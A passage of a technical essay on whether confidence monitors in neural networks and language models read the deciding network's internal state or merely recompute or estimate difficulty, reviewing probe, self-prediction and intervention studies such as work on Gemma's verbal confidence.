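On CIFAR-100, more than half of the small improvement came from the stage that cut the connection to the classifier. The finished ConfidNet receives the photograph but nothing from the classifier, not even its answer. If a hardware fault made the classifier answer "dog" instead of "wolf", ConfidNet's output would stay the same. It can still predict the classifier's performance because the classifier normally processes a given photograph the same way every time. The copied encoder probably also computes many of the same features as the classifier, but this similarity comes from their common origin. Like a recomputing monitor, the finished network evaluates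 the photograph itself, but it can't compare its result with the classifier's actual answer.

### Networks that bet on another network

Psychologists had earlier built monitors that stayed connected to the decider. Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, trained a network to recognise the ten digits as they appear on a digital watch. Its 100 hidden units fed a second network, which learned to bet high when the first network was right and low when it was wrong.

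Despite this connection, much of the betting could have followed the first network's overall accuracy. Early in training, the first network got most digits wrong and the second mostly bet low. Later, the first network became accurate and the second mostly bet high. In between, around the 40th of 200 rounds of training, the first network was right half the time and the bets were no better than chance. A monitor given only the first network's recent accuracy would produce the same pattern.

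*Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) compared two kinds of wiring. In a simulated card game, the monitor again received the hidden units' activations. In simulations of blindsight and artificial grammar learning, the first network had to reproduce its input, and the monitor received the difference between each input unit and the matching output unit. This monitor had no direct connection to the hidden units, but the output units' activations determined the first network's answer, so the monitor could still receive information about the strength of the decision.

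Pasquali and colleagues prefer the monitor that compares input with output. They argue that metacognition requires access to the first network's knowledge from outside the causal chain from stimulus to response. On their view, the monitor in the card game remains specific to one task and does not represent whether the first network's knowledge is accurate. To show that the comparing monitor could transfer, they trained it on random patterns, reset the first network and trained that network on the grammar. After long training, the first network classified 98% of the letter strings correctly, and 65% of the bets were advantageous. Always betting high would have been advantageous 98% of the time. Because the first network made errors on only 2% of trials, the result provides little evidence about how well the monitor detected them.

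In the blindsight simulation, accuracy was about 80% for both clear and noisy stimuli, but the share of advantageous bets fell from 66% to 48.5% when the stimuli were noisy. Although Pasquali and colleagues treat 48.5% as chance, the monitor's bets still distinguished correct answers from errors. With noisy stimuli, it bet high after 37% of correct answers and 9% of errors, compared with 63% and 23% for clear stimuli. Type-2 d′ was therefore about 1.0 for noisy stimuli and 1.1 for clear ones, so most of the change was in how readily the monitor bet high.

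A monitor that works independently of the task is useful, but this independence isn't evidence of privileged access, because an outside observer who could see the input and output units could do the same subtraction.

### Probes that read the question and probes that read the answer

For language models, the position in the text at which a probe reads determines which states can reach it. The probe in *No Answer Needed* reads the activations at the last token of the question, before the model has produced any of its answer. The researchers averaged the activations separately for questions the model later got right and wrong. With w as the difference between these averages and μ as their midpoint, a new question's score is

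(h − μ) · w / ‖w‖.

They derived w from trivia questions. On other trivia questions, the probe did slightly worse than an assessor given only an external summary of the question. It beat the best alternative by 5 to 18 AUROC points on questions about which country a city is in, and by 10 to 22 points on questions about the birth years of notable people. Neither method worked well on mathematical word problems. The transfer suggests that the activations contain information about the model's knowledge that the external summary lacks or makes harder to use. But the probe runs before the model generates an answer, so it cannot read states that arise during generation.

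Even a question-only probe can succeed by recognising types of question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that if a model is strong in science and weak in history, the topic alone predicts its errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark design that combines easy questions about the period before a model's training cutoff with questions about later events. A correctness probe could succeed on such a benchmark just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. As a control, the paper uses a classifier trained only on prompt features such as year, topic, length and keywords. It counts only the probe's improvement over this classifier as evidence of internal information.

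Seo and colleagues prefer to probe before the answer because a probe that reads a finished answer may just be judging its text. But an early probe may read the model's state before the decision has formed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a test of a probe trained to predict the model's eventual choice on multiple-choice questions, applied at a point in the model's reasoning before the answer appears. On 155 attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's own option only 17.4%. When two attempts at the same question ended in different options, it matched each attempt's own option 54% of the time, which was not distinguishable from chance. About 88% of the readable answers in the dataset were correct, so training the probe to predict the model's choice was nearly the same as training it to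 predict the correct option, and it seems to have learned mostly the latter.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states improve error detection after the answer is complete, when added to a baseline that combines the question, the answer's text and token scores, and the agreement between repeated answers. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. When the models had to supply the official identifier of a weakness or attack technique, hidden states raised the AUROC for detecting invented identifiers by only 0.002 and 0.004. For Qwen, the identifier alone already gave an AUROC of 0.983, which left little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions the gains were 0.029 and 0.060, and Llama's fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full response.

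These gains could understate the probe's access to the decision, because the baseline already includes the token scores, which come from the model's final layer and are the closest quantity here to X_act. A probe that read those scores perfectly but read nothing else would show no gain over the baseline.

### Which reasoning failures a probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues examined longer answers in October 2026, using hard mathematics problems and two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. To sort the wrong solutions, they restarted the model from many points in each one, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and measured how often it reached the correct answer. They then trained a probe on whether each final answer was right, and counted a wrong solution as missed if the probe gave it a confidence of at least 0.5. The results for the larger model were:

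| Type of failure | Success on restarting | Missed by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model's ability | Never above 10% | 80% |
| Single-step failure | Above 10% until one step, then never again | 81% |
| Near miss | Still above 10% at the last point tested | 47% |

The probe was well calibrated overall. It was highly confident in most wrong solutions, but this had a limited effect on calibration because only 17% of the solutions were wrong. The probe was best at detecting failures that another attempt might fix. This may be because after a decisive mistake the model often continues as smoothly as it would in a correct solution.

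The pattern may not be specific to hidden states. The probe's AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.81, against 0.77 for a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked. This lead was smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had set as the minimum for concluding that the probe used hidden-state information. They did not measure which failures the text classifier missed. A mistake in the recorded token positions also caused the probe's last reading to come from an earlier step than intended in about half the solutions.

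Subhnil and colleagues reversed the pattern by training another probe on the same hidden states, with the measured success rates as targets for wrong solutions. The original probe scored a single-step failure higher than a near miss in 76% of pairs, while the new one did so in 40%. The difference cannot come from the hidden states, since both probes received the same ones, but the new targets may not fully explain it because the probes also differed in other parts of their design.

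### What a wiring diagram can settle

Changing a state of the decider cannot change the confidence if no path leads from that state to the monitor. The table applies this test to the designs above, ignoring effects that pass through the text of an answer. It also includes a design from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to say whether they knew the answer to a question.

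| Monitor | Decider's states that can reach it |
|---|---|
| ConfidNet on the classifier's activations | Those up to the second-to-last layer |
| ConfidNet with its own encoder | None |
| Betting network on hidden units | The hidden units |
| Betting network on input–output differences | The output units, and the hidden units through them |
| Probe at the end of the question | Those from reading the question |
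| Probe on the finished answer | Those from the question and the answer, up to the layer it reads |
| Separate "do you know this?" prompt | None from the run that produces the answer |

Park and colleagues ask for the answer and the self-assessment in separate contexts. Their training raised type-2 d′ from 0.29 to 1.02 for one small model, Qwen2.5 3B, and improved its judgments about newly learned fictional facts. During self-assessment, the model can repeat much of the computation with the same weights, but it cannot access the internal states from the original run. The same was true when Gemma checked its answers in a new prompt.

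A confidence head can receive everything a classifier uses to choose its answer without using the information that determines that answer. Suppose a classifier computes its wolf–dog margin as v · h, where h is the activations of its second-to-last layer, and a linear head on the same layer computes its confidence from u · h. If u and v are at right angles, moving h along v changes the margin, and can even change the answer, but the confidence stays the same. The quantity u · h might represent how blurred the photograph is, in which case the head would be a difficulty monitor.

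For a linear head, an engineer can check the angle between u and v. But a linear head cannot turn the margin into a sensible confidence, because v · h has opposite signs for wolves and dogs, and confidence should rise as the margin widens in either direction. A head with several layers, like ConfidNet, can compute the size of the margin. Whether it does depends on its trained weights, and an engineer can test this directly by changing the margin and measuring the confidence.

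## Comparing a monitor with an outside observer

When researchers can't trace a monitor's connections, as with people and most commercial language models, they can compare the monitor with an outside observer. Both rate the decider's answers, and the researchers check whose ratings better separate correct answers from errors. A system has a self-advantage if its own states predict its correctness better than an outside observer does.

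### From a self-advantage to internal access

The argument from a self-advantage to internal access goes like this:

1. The observer gets the same input and the same answer as the monitor.
2. The observer is equally good at evaluating the input, and knows equally well what mistakes the decider tends to make.
3. So the observer lacks nothing that the monitor has, except perhaps the decider's internal state.
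4. The monitor still predicts correctness better.
5. So the monitor's advantage comes from the decider's internal state.

If premises 1, 2 and 4 are true, this is a good argument. But several of the studies below instead infer a lack of access from the lack of a self-advantage. That doesn't follow, because the observer may have its own evaluation of the input, which the monitor lacks.

In the table, the decider is the noisy classifier with d′ = 2. Each outside observer is another classifier that has independent noise and also receives the decider's answer.

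| Monitor | AUROC2 | Observer's d′ | Observer's AUROC2 | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads X_act exactly | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Reads X_act exactly | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Reads X_act exactly | 0.80 | 2 | 0.92 | −0.12 |
| Recomputes with d′ = 2 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.16 |

As in the earlier comparison, the perfect reader does worse than an independent observer who is as good as the decider. The monitor with no access to internal states shows the largest self-advantage, because the observer it is compared with is a poor judge of photographs. Researchers therefore need to check whether the observer was too poor a judge when they get a positive result, or too good a one when they get a null result.

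In the extreme case, an observer has a copy of a decider that has no internal noise. The copy computes the same margin from the same photograph, so no monitor could have a self-advantage over that observer. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, avoid this problem by counting a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with equal or less computation. On their definition, reading a thermometer to learn that you have a fever is not introspection, since anyone else could read it too.

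### Judging another person's confidence

Vuillaume, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication*, ran the comparison with pairs of people. One person, the agent, heard two tones, one always at 500 Hz and the other between 504 and 518 Hz. She pressed a key to show which was higher and rated her confidence from 1 to 4 on a hidden keypad. The other person watched her and guessed the rating. The analysis covered 48 women, who each took both roles and completed 250 trials per condition.

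| Who gave the rating | What she had to go on | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, working alone | The tones and her own decision | 0.60 |
| Observer with sound | The tones and the agent's behaviour | 0.59 |
| Observer without sound | The agent's behaviour | 0.53 |
| Agent, watching a silent video of herself | Her own earlier behaviour | 0.53 |

All four values were significantly above 0.5. Observers who heard the tones did as well as agents working alone (Bayes factor 0.17, favouring no difference). Without the tones, people were no better at judging themselves on video than at judging someone else. Vuillaume and colleagues conclude that performing the task gave people no privileged access to their confidence, and suggest that people may evaluate themselves as an external observer would. This fits Fleming and Daw's proposal that rating one's own decision is equivalent to judging another actor's.

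The data support that conclusion less strongly than the matching scores suggest. The agents' d′ was about 1, and at a single level of difficulty, an agent with that d′ that read its own evidence perfectly would score only 0.66. An independent observer with the same hearing could reach 0.76 when judging whether the agent was right. So it could be that the agents read their own evidence imperfectly, the observers judged the tones for themselves, and the two methods happened to give similar scores.

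The observers also had a different task, which was to guess how confident the agent was. An observer who noticed a mistake should still have given a high rating if the agent looked sure of herself, so their 0.59 probably understates how much they knew about correctness. But the 0.60 comes from an earlier session, and the agents scored 0.62 on the trials that the observers with sound watched.

Premise 1 also failed, in a way that helped the observers. They saw the agent's face and hands, her answer, and how long she took to give it. Response time accounted for 42% of the link between the agent's confidence and the observer's guess when the observer heard the tones, and 49% when the observer didn't. Slow responses often mean weak evidence, so response time gave the observers a clue to the agent's internal state. The argument requires an observer who hears the tones and learns the answer but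 cannot see the agent, and the experiment had no such condition.

An observer can also do badly because of mistaken beliefs about the decider. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, had people watch a human or an artificial agent make perceptual choices and judge how confident the agent was. Observers used task difficulty and the agent's accuracy and response times, but they attributed more confidence to the artificial agent even when it behaved identically to the human. If a monitor outperforms observers like these, it may do so because it uses a more accurate estimate of the decider's abilities.

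### Models that predict their own behaviour

With language models, researchers can give the observer the decider's complete record. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) asked models about their behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might have to give the second character of the response it would produce if asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". Asking about a property of the response kept the model from just giving the response. The researchers then ran the prompt from the hypothetical separately to see what the model did.

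Each model trained on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a different model trained on the same number of examples of that behaviour. On kinds of task that neither had seen in training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted it with 36.6%. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points. More data didn't help the outside observer much. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

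The comparison was run in both directions. If one model were better at such questions in general, it would have won both times. Each model won when it was the target, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result.

A further experiment tested whether the models had just memorised facts about themselves. After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no hypothetical questions. On prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

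However, this evidence doesn't show that the models read a state of the decider. The prediction and the behaviour came from separate runs, so nothing computed in one could reach the other. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out internally what it would answer, and then works out the second character of that answer. A sceptic commenting on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave a simpler description, in which a trained model treats the question as "What is the third letter of the answer to this?" and answers that.

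Under both descriptions, the model is a recomputing monitor that uses the decider's own weights. This gives it an advantage over other models, which would have to imitate those weights, but the advantage comes from repeating the computation. The models also failed on properties that would require a long simulation, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

The advantage doesn't appear for every kind of self-prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used the same design with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which learned to predict how their own behaviour would differ under changed conditions. In both cases, the other model predicted these differences just as well after training on the same data.

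The outside observer can be much simpler than a language model. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) revisited the experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. In that experiment, models predicted which of two competing answers was dominant in their own activations. Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers using only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", which are the lists of numbers that represent the words before the network processes them. In a three-way classification, the classifiers were right 50–57% of the time, compared with 42–54% for the models.

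The classifiers learned from several hundred examples and the models from only 30, so the comparison was uneven. It still shows that an observer can predict these labels from the input alone, so a model's success at the task is not evidence that it has access to its internal states.

### Similar models as observers

GPT-4o and Llama differ in training data, size and design, so each is a rather distant observer of the other. A model might predict itself best only because no other model resembles it as closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by comparing 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some pairs had little in common, while others differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

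For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, the study measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log-probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. The prompted measure came from asking the model which sentence was better English. The study then correlated model A's prompted preferences with model B's direct preferences, for every combination of A and B. If A has access to its own probabilities, its prompted preferences should correlate more strongly with its own direct preferences than with those of an almost identical model.

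The researchers found that more similar models agreed more, but a model's prompted answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a version trained from a different random start. The same was true when the models chose between two continuations of a text, even when the text was a random sequence of words with no correct continuation.

This is a fairly strong objection to using unrelated models as observers, but the null result behind it has limits. The correlations for grammar never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, which left little room for a self-advantage to show. The analysis that adjusted for similarity also assumed a straight-line relationship. A model's similarity to itself is always 1, the far end of that line, so if the true relationship flattens out there, the adjustment will hide a self-advantage. The comparison with differently started versions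 of a model avoids this problem, but only the OLMo-2 family had such versions.

The two results are compatible because the models in this study had no training in self-prediction, while those of Binder and colleagues needed it to do well. Testing the similarity objection on Binder and colleagues' result would require training a model nearly identical to Llama on Llama's behaviour. If that model predicted Llama as well as Llama predicts itself, the advantage would be shared by similar networks.

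More recent work doesn't settle the matter. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an observer fine-tuned from the assistant it reports on. It outperformed external models trained on the same data, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't show whether it can report internal states that leave no trace in the assistant's outputs. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The explanations were often more faithful to the trained model's own behaviour than to that of the model it was supposed to describe. This happened only when the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's own behaviour, so similarity seems to help a model learn to describe itself, as well as being a rival explanation for its success.

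### Reporting the sampling temperature

Temperature controls how often the software picks improbable words from a model's output probabilities. Comşa and Shanahan found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly report whether its temperature was high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to do the same with sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs, a creature from a video game. When told to write a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, and when told to write a "factual" one, they reported a low temperature, whatever the actual setting.

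In a second experiment, each model judged the temperature of its own sentences and of sentences written by the other models. The models judged their own sentences no more accurately than the others' and did no better than chance on either.

This is good evidence that the reports came from the style of the text, but it reveals little about access to a decision. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the setting can affect the network only through the words chosen. A model could still have had some advantage, because it could compare those words with the probabilities it would have given them. But when neither insiders nor outsiders perform above chance, comparing them can't detect an advantage.

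### Predicting correctness across models

The studies by Binder and both groups led by Song concern behaviour, preferences and settings. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model predicts the correctness of its own answers better than other models do, which is the question that matters most for confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own correctness and each other's on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. One version of the predictor saw only the question, and the other also saw the response. The table gives the AUROC.

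| Predictor | Model whose answers it judges | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When the response was visible, Qwen was far better than Llama at judging whether Llama's answers were correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it scores 83.5% on MMLU compared with Llama's 78.3%. Someone who knows the right answer can mark another person's work without knowing how they produced it.

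Averaging over both models removes most of the effect of general ability. With only the question, self-prediction averages 0.755 and cross-prediction 0.743. With the response, the averages are 0.813 and 0.830. In a smaller pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, self-prediction is also slightly ahead with the question alone (0.729 against 0.720) and slightly behind with the response (0.783 against 0.797).

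These differences are small enough to be noise, but the signal detection model predicts the reversal, because a monitor that is given the answer is worse at recognising the decider's errors if it resembles the decider. In a test of five language models that involved no training, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B each judged their own answers less well than those of any other model.

Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models. This shared predictor judged Qwen3-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's own record. They conclude that predicting correctness is a general skill, learned from past results, that does not depend on introspection. The shared predictor may have scored higher partly because it had more training data, with eight records instead of one.

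The paper is probably right that, in practice, the best judge of a model's answers is often a stronger model with a good record to learn from. But the result is limited as evidence about whether a model has access to its own internal states. Every predictor worked from text in a new prompt, so none could read the states that produced the answer, and the comparison was only between different ways of recomputing.

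### How agreement can hide access

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used the models' hidden states directly. They gave each question to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and recorded the activations at the question's last token. For each target model, they trained linear probes to predict whether it would answer correctly. One probe used the target's own activations, and others used those of the other two models and of a separate embedding model. The questions came from three factual recall datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematics datasets (MATH and GSM1K).

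On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no general advantage. A peer's activations predicted Llama and Qwen about as well as their own did. Gemma's own activations had a small advantage on factual questions, but they were usually also the best external source for predicting the other two models. This suggests Gemma simply represents questions more informatively.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding something. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. An example shows why this matters. Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 questions with these results:

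| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 600 | 100 |
| A wrong | 100 | 200 |

An observer who knows only whether B was right can predict A's correctness with an AUROC of 0.76. A probe that reads a signal in A would also have an AUROC of 0.76 if the signal depended only on whether A was right and was positive for 86% of A's correct answers and 33% of its errors. AUROC on the full set therefore doesn't distinguish the probe, which has access to A, from the observer, who has none.

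On the 200 questions where A and B disagree, A is right exactly when B is wrong. The probe's AUROC is still 0.76, but the observer's falls to 0. Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained their probes on all the questions and tested them again on the subsets where the models disagreed. Testing on these subsets also removes much of the effect of general difficulty, because one model got each question right and the other got it wrong.

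On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its correctness better than any peer's did, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was about 5%. On mathematics, the model's own activations still had no advantage. More flexible probes gave the same results.

The 5% is a share of the distance between the best observer's score and a perfect score, so the advantage is smaller than it sounds. When the analysis added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as a possible observer, the models' own activations beat the best observer by only 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, and seven of the nine differences were significant. These figures imply that, in the cases that reveal a self-advantage, the best observers scored between about 0.48 and 0.56 and the models' own activations between about 0.50 and 0.57, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the full sets, the scores were roughly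 0.73 to 0.81.

### Does the disagreement test favour the insider?

The example also shows a problem with the method. The observer's score fell to 0 because its signal about B became misleading. Suppose Gemma's activations contain information about what Gemma knows, while Llama's contain only general information about the question. A probe trained to predict Llama from Gemma's activations will learn to use the information about Gemma, because the two models usually agree. On questions where they disagree, that information misleads the probe. Llama's own activations will then predict Llama better, even though they contain nothing specific to Llama.

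Ashuach and colleagues consider the related possibility that the disagreement questions are simply harder. They reply that harder questions would lower the performance of all the probes equally, whereas the performance of the peers' probes fell more. But a misleading signal would also lower the performance of the peers' probes more, so the reply doesn't address that possibility.

The finding still has some value despite this problem, because Gemma's own signal can mislead the external probe only if Gemma has one. Ashuach and colleagues report that the self-advantage on factual questions held for every pair of models. If this is right, at least one model in each pair has activations with information specific to itself, so at least two of the three models must have it. But the size of the gap depends on both how much a model's own signal helps and how much the peer's signal misleads, so it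 can't show how much any one model's activations reveal about that model.

Marking errors could also matter more here than usual. If the marking program wrongly rejects one model's answer to a question both models got right, the question moves into the disagreement subset. Such errors are therefore concentrated in these subsets, where they probably push most of the scores towards chance.

### What the probes could have read

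The probes read each model's activations before it began to answer. The models always chose the most probable token, so a given question produced the same activations and answer every time. The self-advantage on factual questions must therefore come from lasting differences between the models, such as which facts they have learned.

The advantage was absent in the early layers, appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and grew in later layers. Ashuach and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is retrieving a memory of the subject. They also replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns. On the three factual datasets, probes using the model's activations for this list retained 54% to 75% of the original performance above chance, so much of the signal may be how familiar the model is with the people and things in the question.

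Familiarity of this kind is an internal state that differs between models, but it isn't the decision variable. A probe that reads it is close to a difficulty monitor adjusted to one model. The probe might get closer to the decision in the last layers. If the answer begins immediately after the question, the activations at the end of the question produce the scores that select the answer's first token. If other text, such as "Answer:", comes in between, those activations only contribute to the later choice.

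In mathematics, the probe takes its reading much further from the answer, because the models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning first, compared with at most 32 for a factual question. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that an outside observer can see what makes a mathematical problem hard, because the difficulty comes from the structure of the problem. They may be right about the difficulty, but when the probe takes its reading, the model has not yet taken the steps that decide whether a particular solution succeeds. A probe placed later in the solution could have a self-advantage that this experiment could not detect.

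## Changing the internal state while the input stays fixed

A comparison with an outside observer depends on how good the observer is. Researchers who can alter the decider's internal state don't need an observer. They can check whether altering that state changes the decider's confidence while the input and the answer stay the same.

### What each monitor would do

As in the opening example, when the photograph and the answer stay the same, only a reading monitor's confidence should change with the decision variable X_act. Suppose an engineer sets X_act to 0.3 in one run and 1.5 in another, and the classifier answers "wolf" both times. With d′ = 2, a monitor that reads X_act exactly outputs 0.65 and 0.95. If the engineer set X_act below zero, the classifier would answer "dog" and the recomputing monitor's confidence would also fall, so only runs with the same answer can distinguish the two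 monitors.

Intervening also removes a weakness of the earlier criterion, which a monitor can meet just by sharing some of the decider's noise. Suppose X_act and the monitor's X_conf both have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for this photograph, and shared noise gives them a correlation of 0.6. When X_act happens to be 0.2, X_conf is on average 1 + 0.6 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.52, but when the engineer sets X_act to 0.2, X_conf is on average 1 because the noise reaching the monitor is unchanged. Under intervention, confidence follows X_act only if there is a causal path from X_act to confidence.

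The meaning of the result depends on what the experimenter alters:

| What the experimenter alters | Reading monitor | Recomputing monitor | Difficulty monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that the decider and the monitor both use | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| The decision variable alone | Changes | No change | No change |
| The monitor's own confidence variable | Changes | Changes | Changes |

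Only the middle row separates the monitors. An experimenter can easily end up in the last row by accident, because the usual way to find confidence in a network is to compare trials with high and low ratings. Altering whatever differs between those trials may change the monitor's output rather than the decider's state.

Zhao and colleagues' work on overconfidence belongs in the last row. They altered components at the final token of the prompt, just before the model outputs its rating. Out of more than 500,000 connections between components, they found 3,000 whose removal eliminated 74–79% of the model's preference for high ratings over low ones. This locates the route by which confidence reaches the report, but it doesn't distinguish a reading monitor from a recomputing one, since both require such a route.

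### When Gemma computes its confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how Gemma 3 27B produces the confidence it states. The model answered 7,858 TriviaQA questions and got 77.4% right. In a new prompt, the researchers showed it each question with its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes without any reasoning. The prompt gave the question and answer, then a line break, then the rating instructions, and ended with "Confidence:".

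Gemma's state at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow it. If that state already contains the confidence, the model computed it before the request arrived. The researchers tested this with five kinds of intervention.

The steering experiment used a "high confidence" direction, computed by subtracting Gemma's average activations over the 25 trials with the lowest confidence from its average over the 25 with the highest. All 50 answers were correct. Adding this direction at the line break raised the confidence ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was greatest in layers 21–25 of the model's 62 at the line break, and in layers 30–35 at the final colon. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

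Patching tests whether a state is sufficient to produce the rating. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other trials, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at one position in one layer. Restoring them at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none.

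Ablation tests whether a state is necessary. Replacing the activations at the line break with an average over high- and low-confidence trials partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly in layer 25. Ablating the activations at the final colon had its effect after layer 30.

The activations at the line break might encode only the answer's content, so the researchers also swapped activations between questions. They put the line-break state from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence trial, leaving its question and answer unchanged. Confidence fell more than when the new state came from another high-confidence trial. The reverse swap raised confidence.

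Finally, they blocked attention, the operation that brings information from earlier tokens into the processing of a later one. In a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, stopping the final colon from attending to the line break changed up to 21% of the ratings, with the largest effect in layers 30–36. Stopping the colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control condition did. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22–28. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

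Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma retrieves a confidence it has already computed rather than computing it when asked. The evidence for early computation is strong, and the main pattern recurred on mathematics and multiple-choice questions and in Qwen 2.5 7B. The evidence against later computation is weaker. In the original prompt, which had longer instructions, blocking every later position from attending to the answer's tokens changed 70% of the ratings. Exempting only the line break from the block reduced this to just 40%, so other positions must also have taken in information about the answer, possibly after the request. The researchers call retrieval the dominant route but not the only one.

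### What Gemma computes it from

A model can recompute early as well as late. The line break comes after the answer, so the state there can't have determined the answer, and all interventions on that state belong in the last row of the table. They show where the monitor's signal is, but not what it depends on.

The researchers therefore compared the ratings with the probabilities from which Gemma had chosen its answers. Six measures based on the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, such as the average and the minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Average log-probability explained only 4.9% of the variance when Gemma rated its confidence in the same run as it answered, and 8.4% when it did so in the separate prompt. If the ratings were based on the process that generated the answer, we might expect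 average log-probability to explain more in the same run. But these regressions capture only linear relationships, and token probabilities leave out much of the decider's state.

The study comes closest to the middle row with its interventions at the colon just before the answer. Gemma's state there produces the answer's first token. In the rating prompt, the answer is already part of the text, so altering this state can't change it. Steering, patching and ablation at this colon all had no more effect on the ratings than at a control position. A linear probe recovered about 20% of the variance in the ratings from this state and about 75% from the line break. (This analysis tuned the probes differently, so its figures are higher than the ones above.)

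A monitor that read this state should have responded, so the result is evidence against such a monitor, but the test has gaps. Steering used a direction associated with confidence ratings, which need not be the direction that widens the gap between the best answer and the runner-up. In the patching experiment, the researchers had hidden the answer, so a monitor that could read the strength of the decision would not have had access to what the decision was. Many answers also have several tokens, and the model computes each one from a different state.

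The network's design also limits what a monitor inside it could read. Later tokens draw on the activations that enter each layer. The model computes the final scores after the last layer, so they can affect later tokens only through the word the model chose. A monitor could therefore read earlier signs of the margin but not the final scores.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret their results as second-order confidence, an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question that is separate from generating the answer. This description also fits a recomputing monitor, and in the error-detection study the same model could evaluate answers it had not written.

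The researchers argue that supplying the answer as text makes no difference, because the model's state depends only on the text so far. With identical text, the new run would reproduce every state of the original run, including those that generated the answer, and a monitor could read them. But the original prompt put the confidence instructions at the start, so the reproduction is only approximate. Ratings from the two prompts correlated at 0.63.

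### Is stored knowledge the state being read?

Someone could object that this defines the decider too narrowly. Gemma answers "Paris" because of what it has learned about France, and the same stored knowledge determines how well "Paris" seems to fit the question. On this view, that knowledge is the relevant internal state, and Gemma draws on it for both its answer and its confidence. A monitor with different knowledge could not draw on it as well, which may explain the small self-advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions.

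This is a reasonable way to use the word "access", and for many practical purposes a model's confidence should reflect what the model knows. But under this usage, every monitor that shares the decider's weights counts as a reading monitor, even one that starts again from the text.

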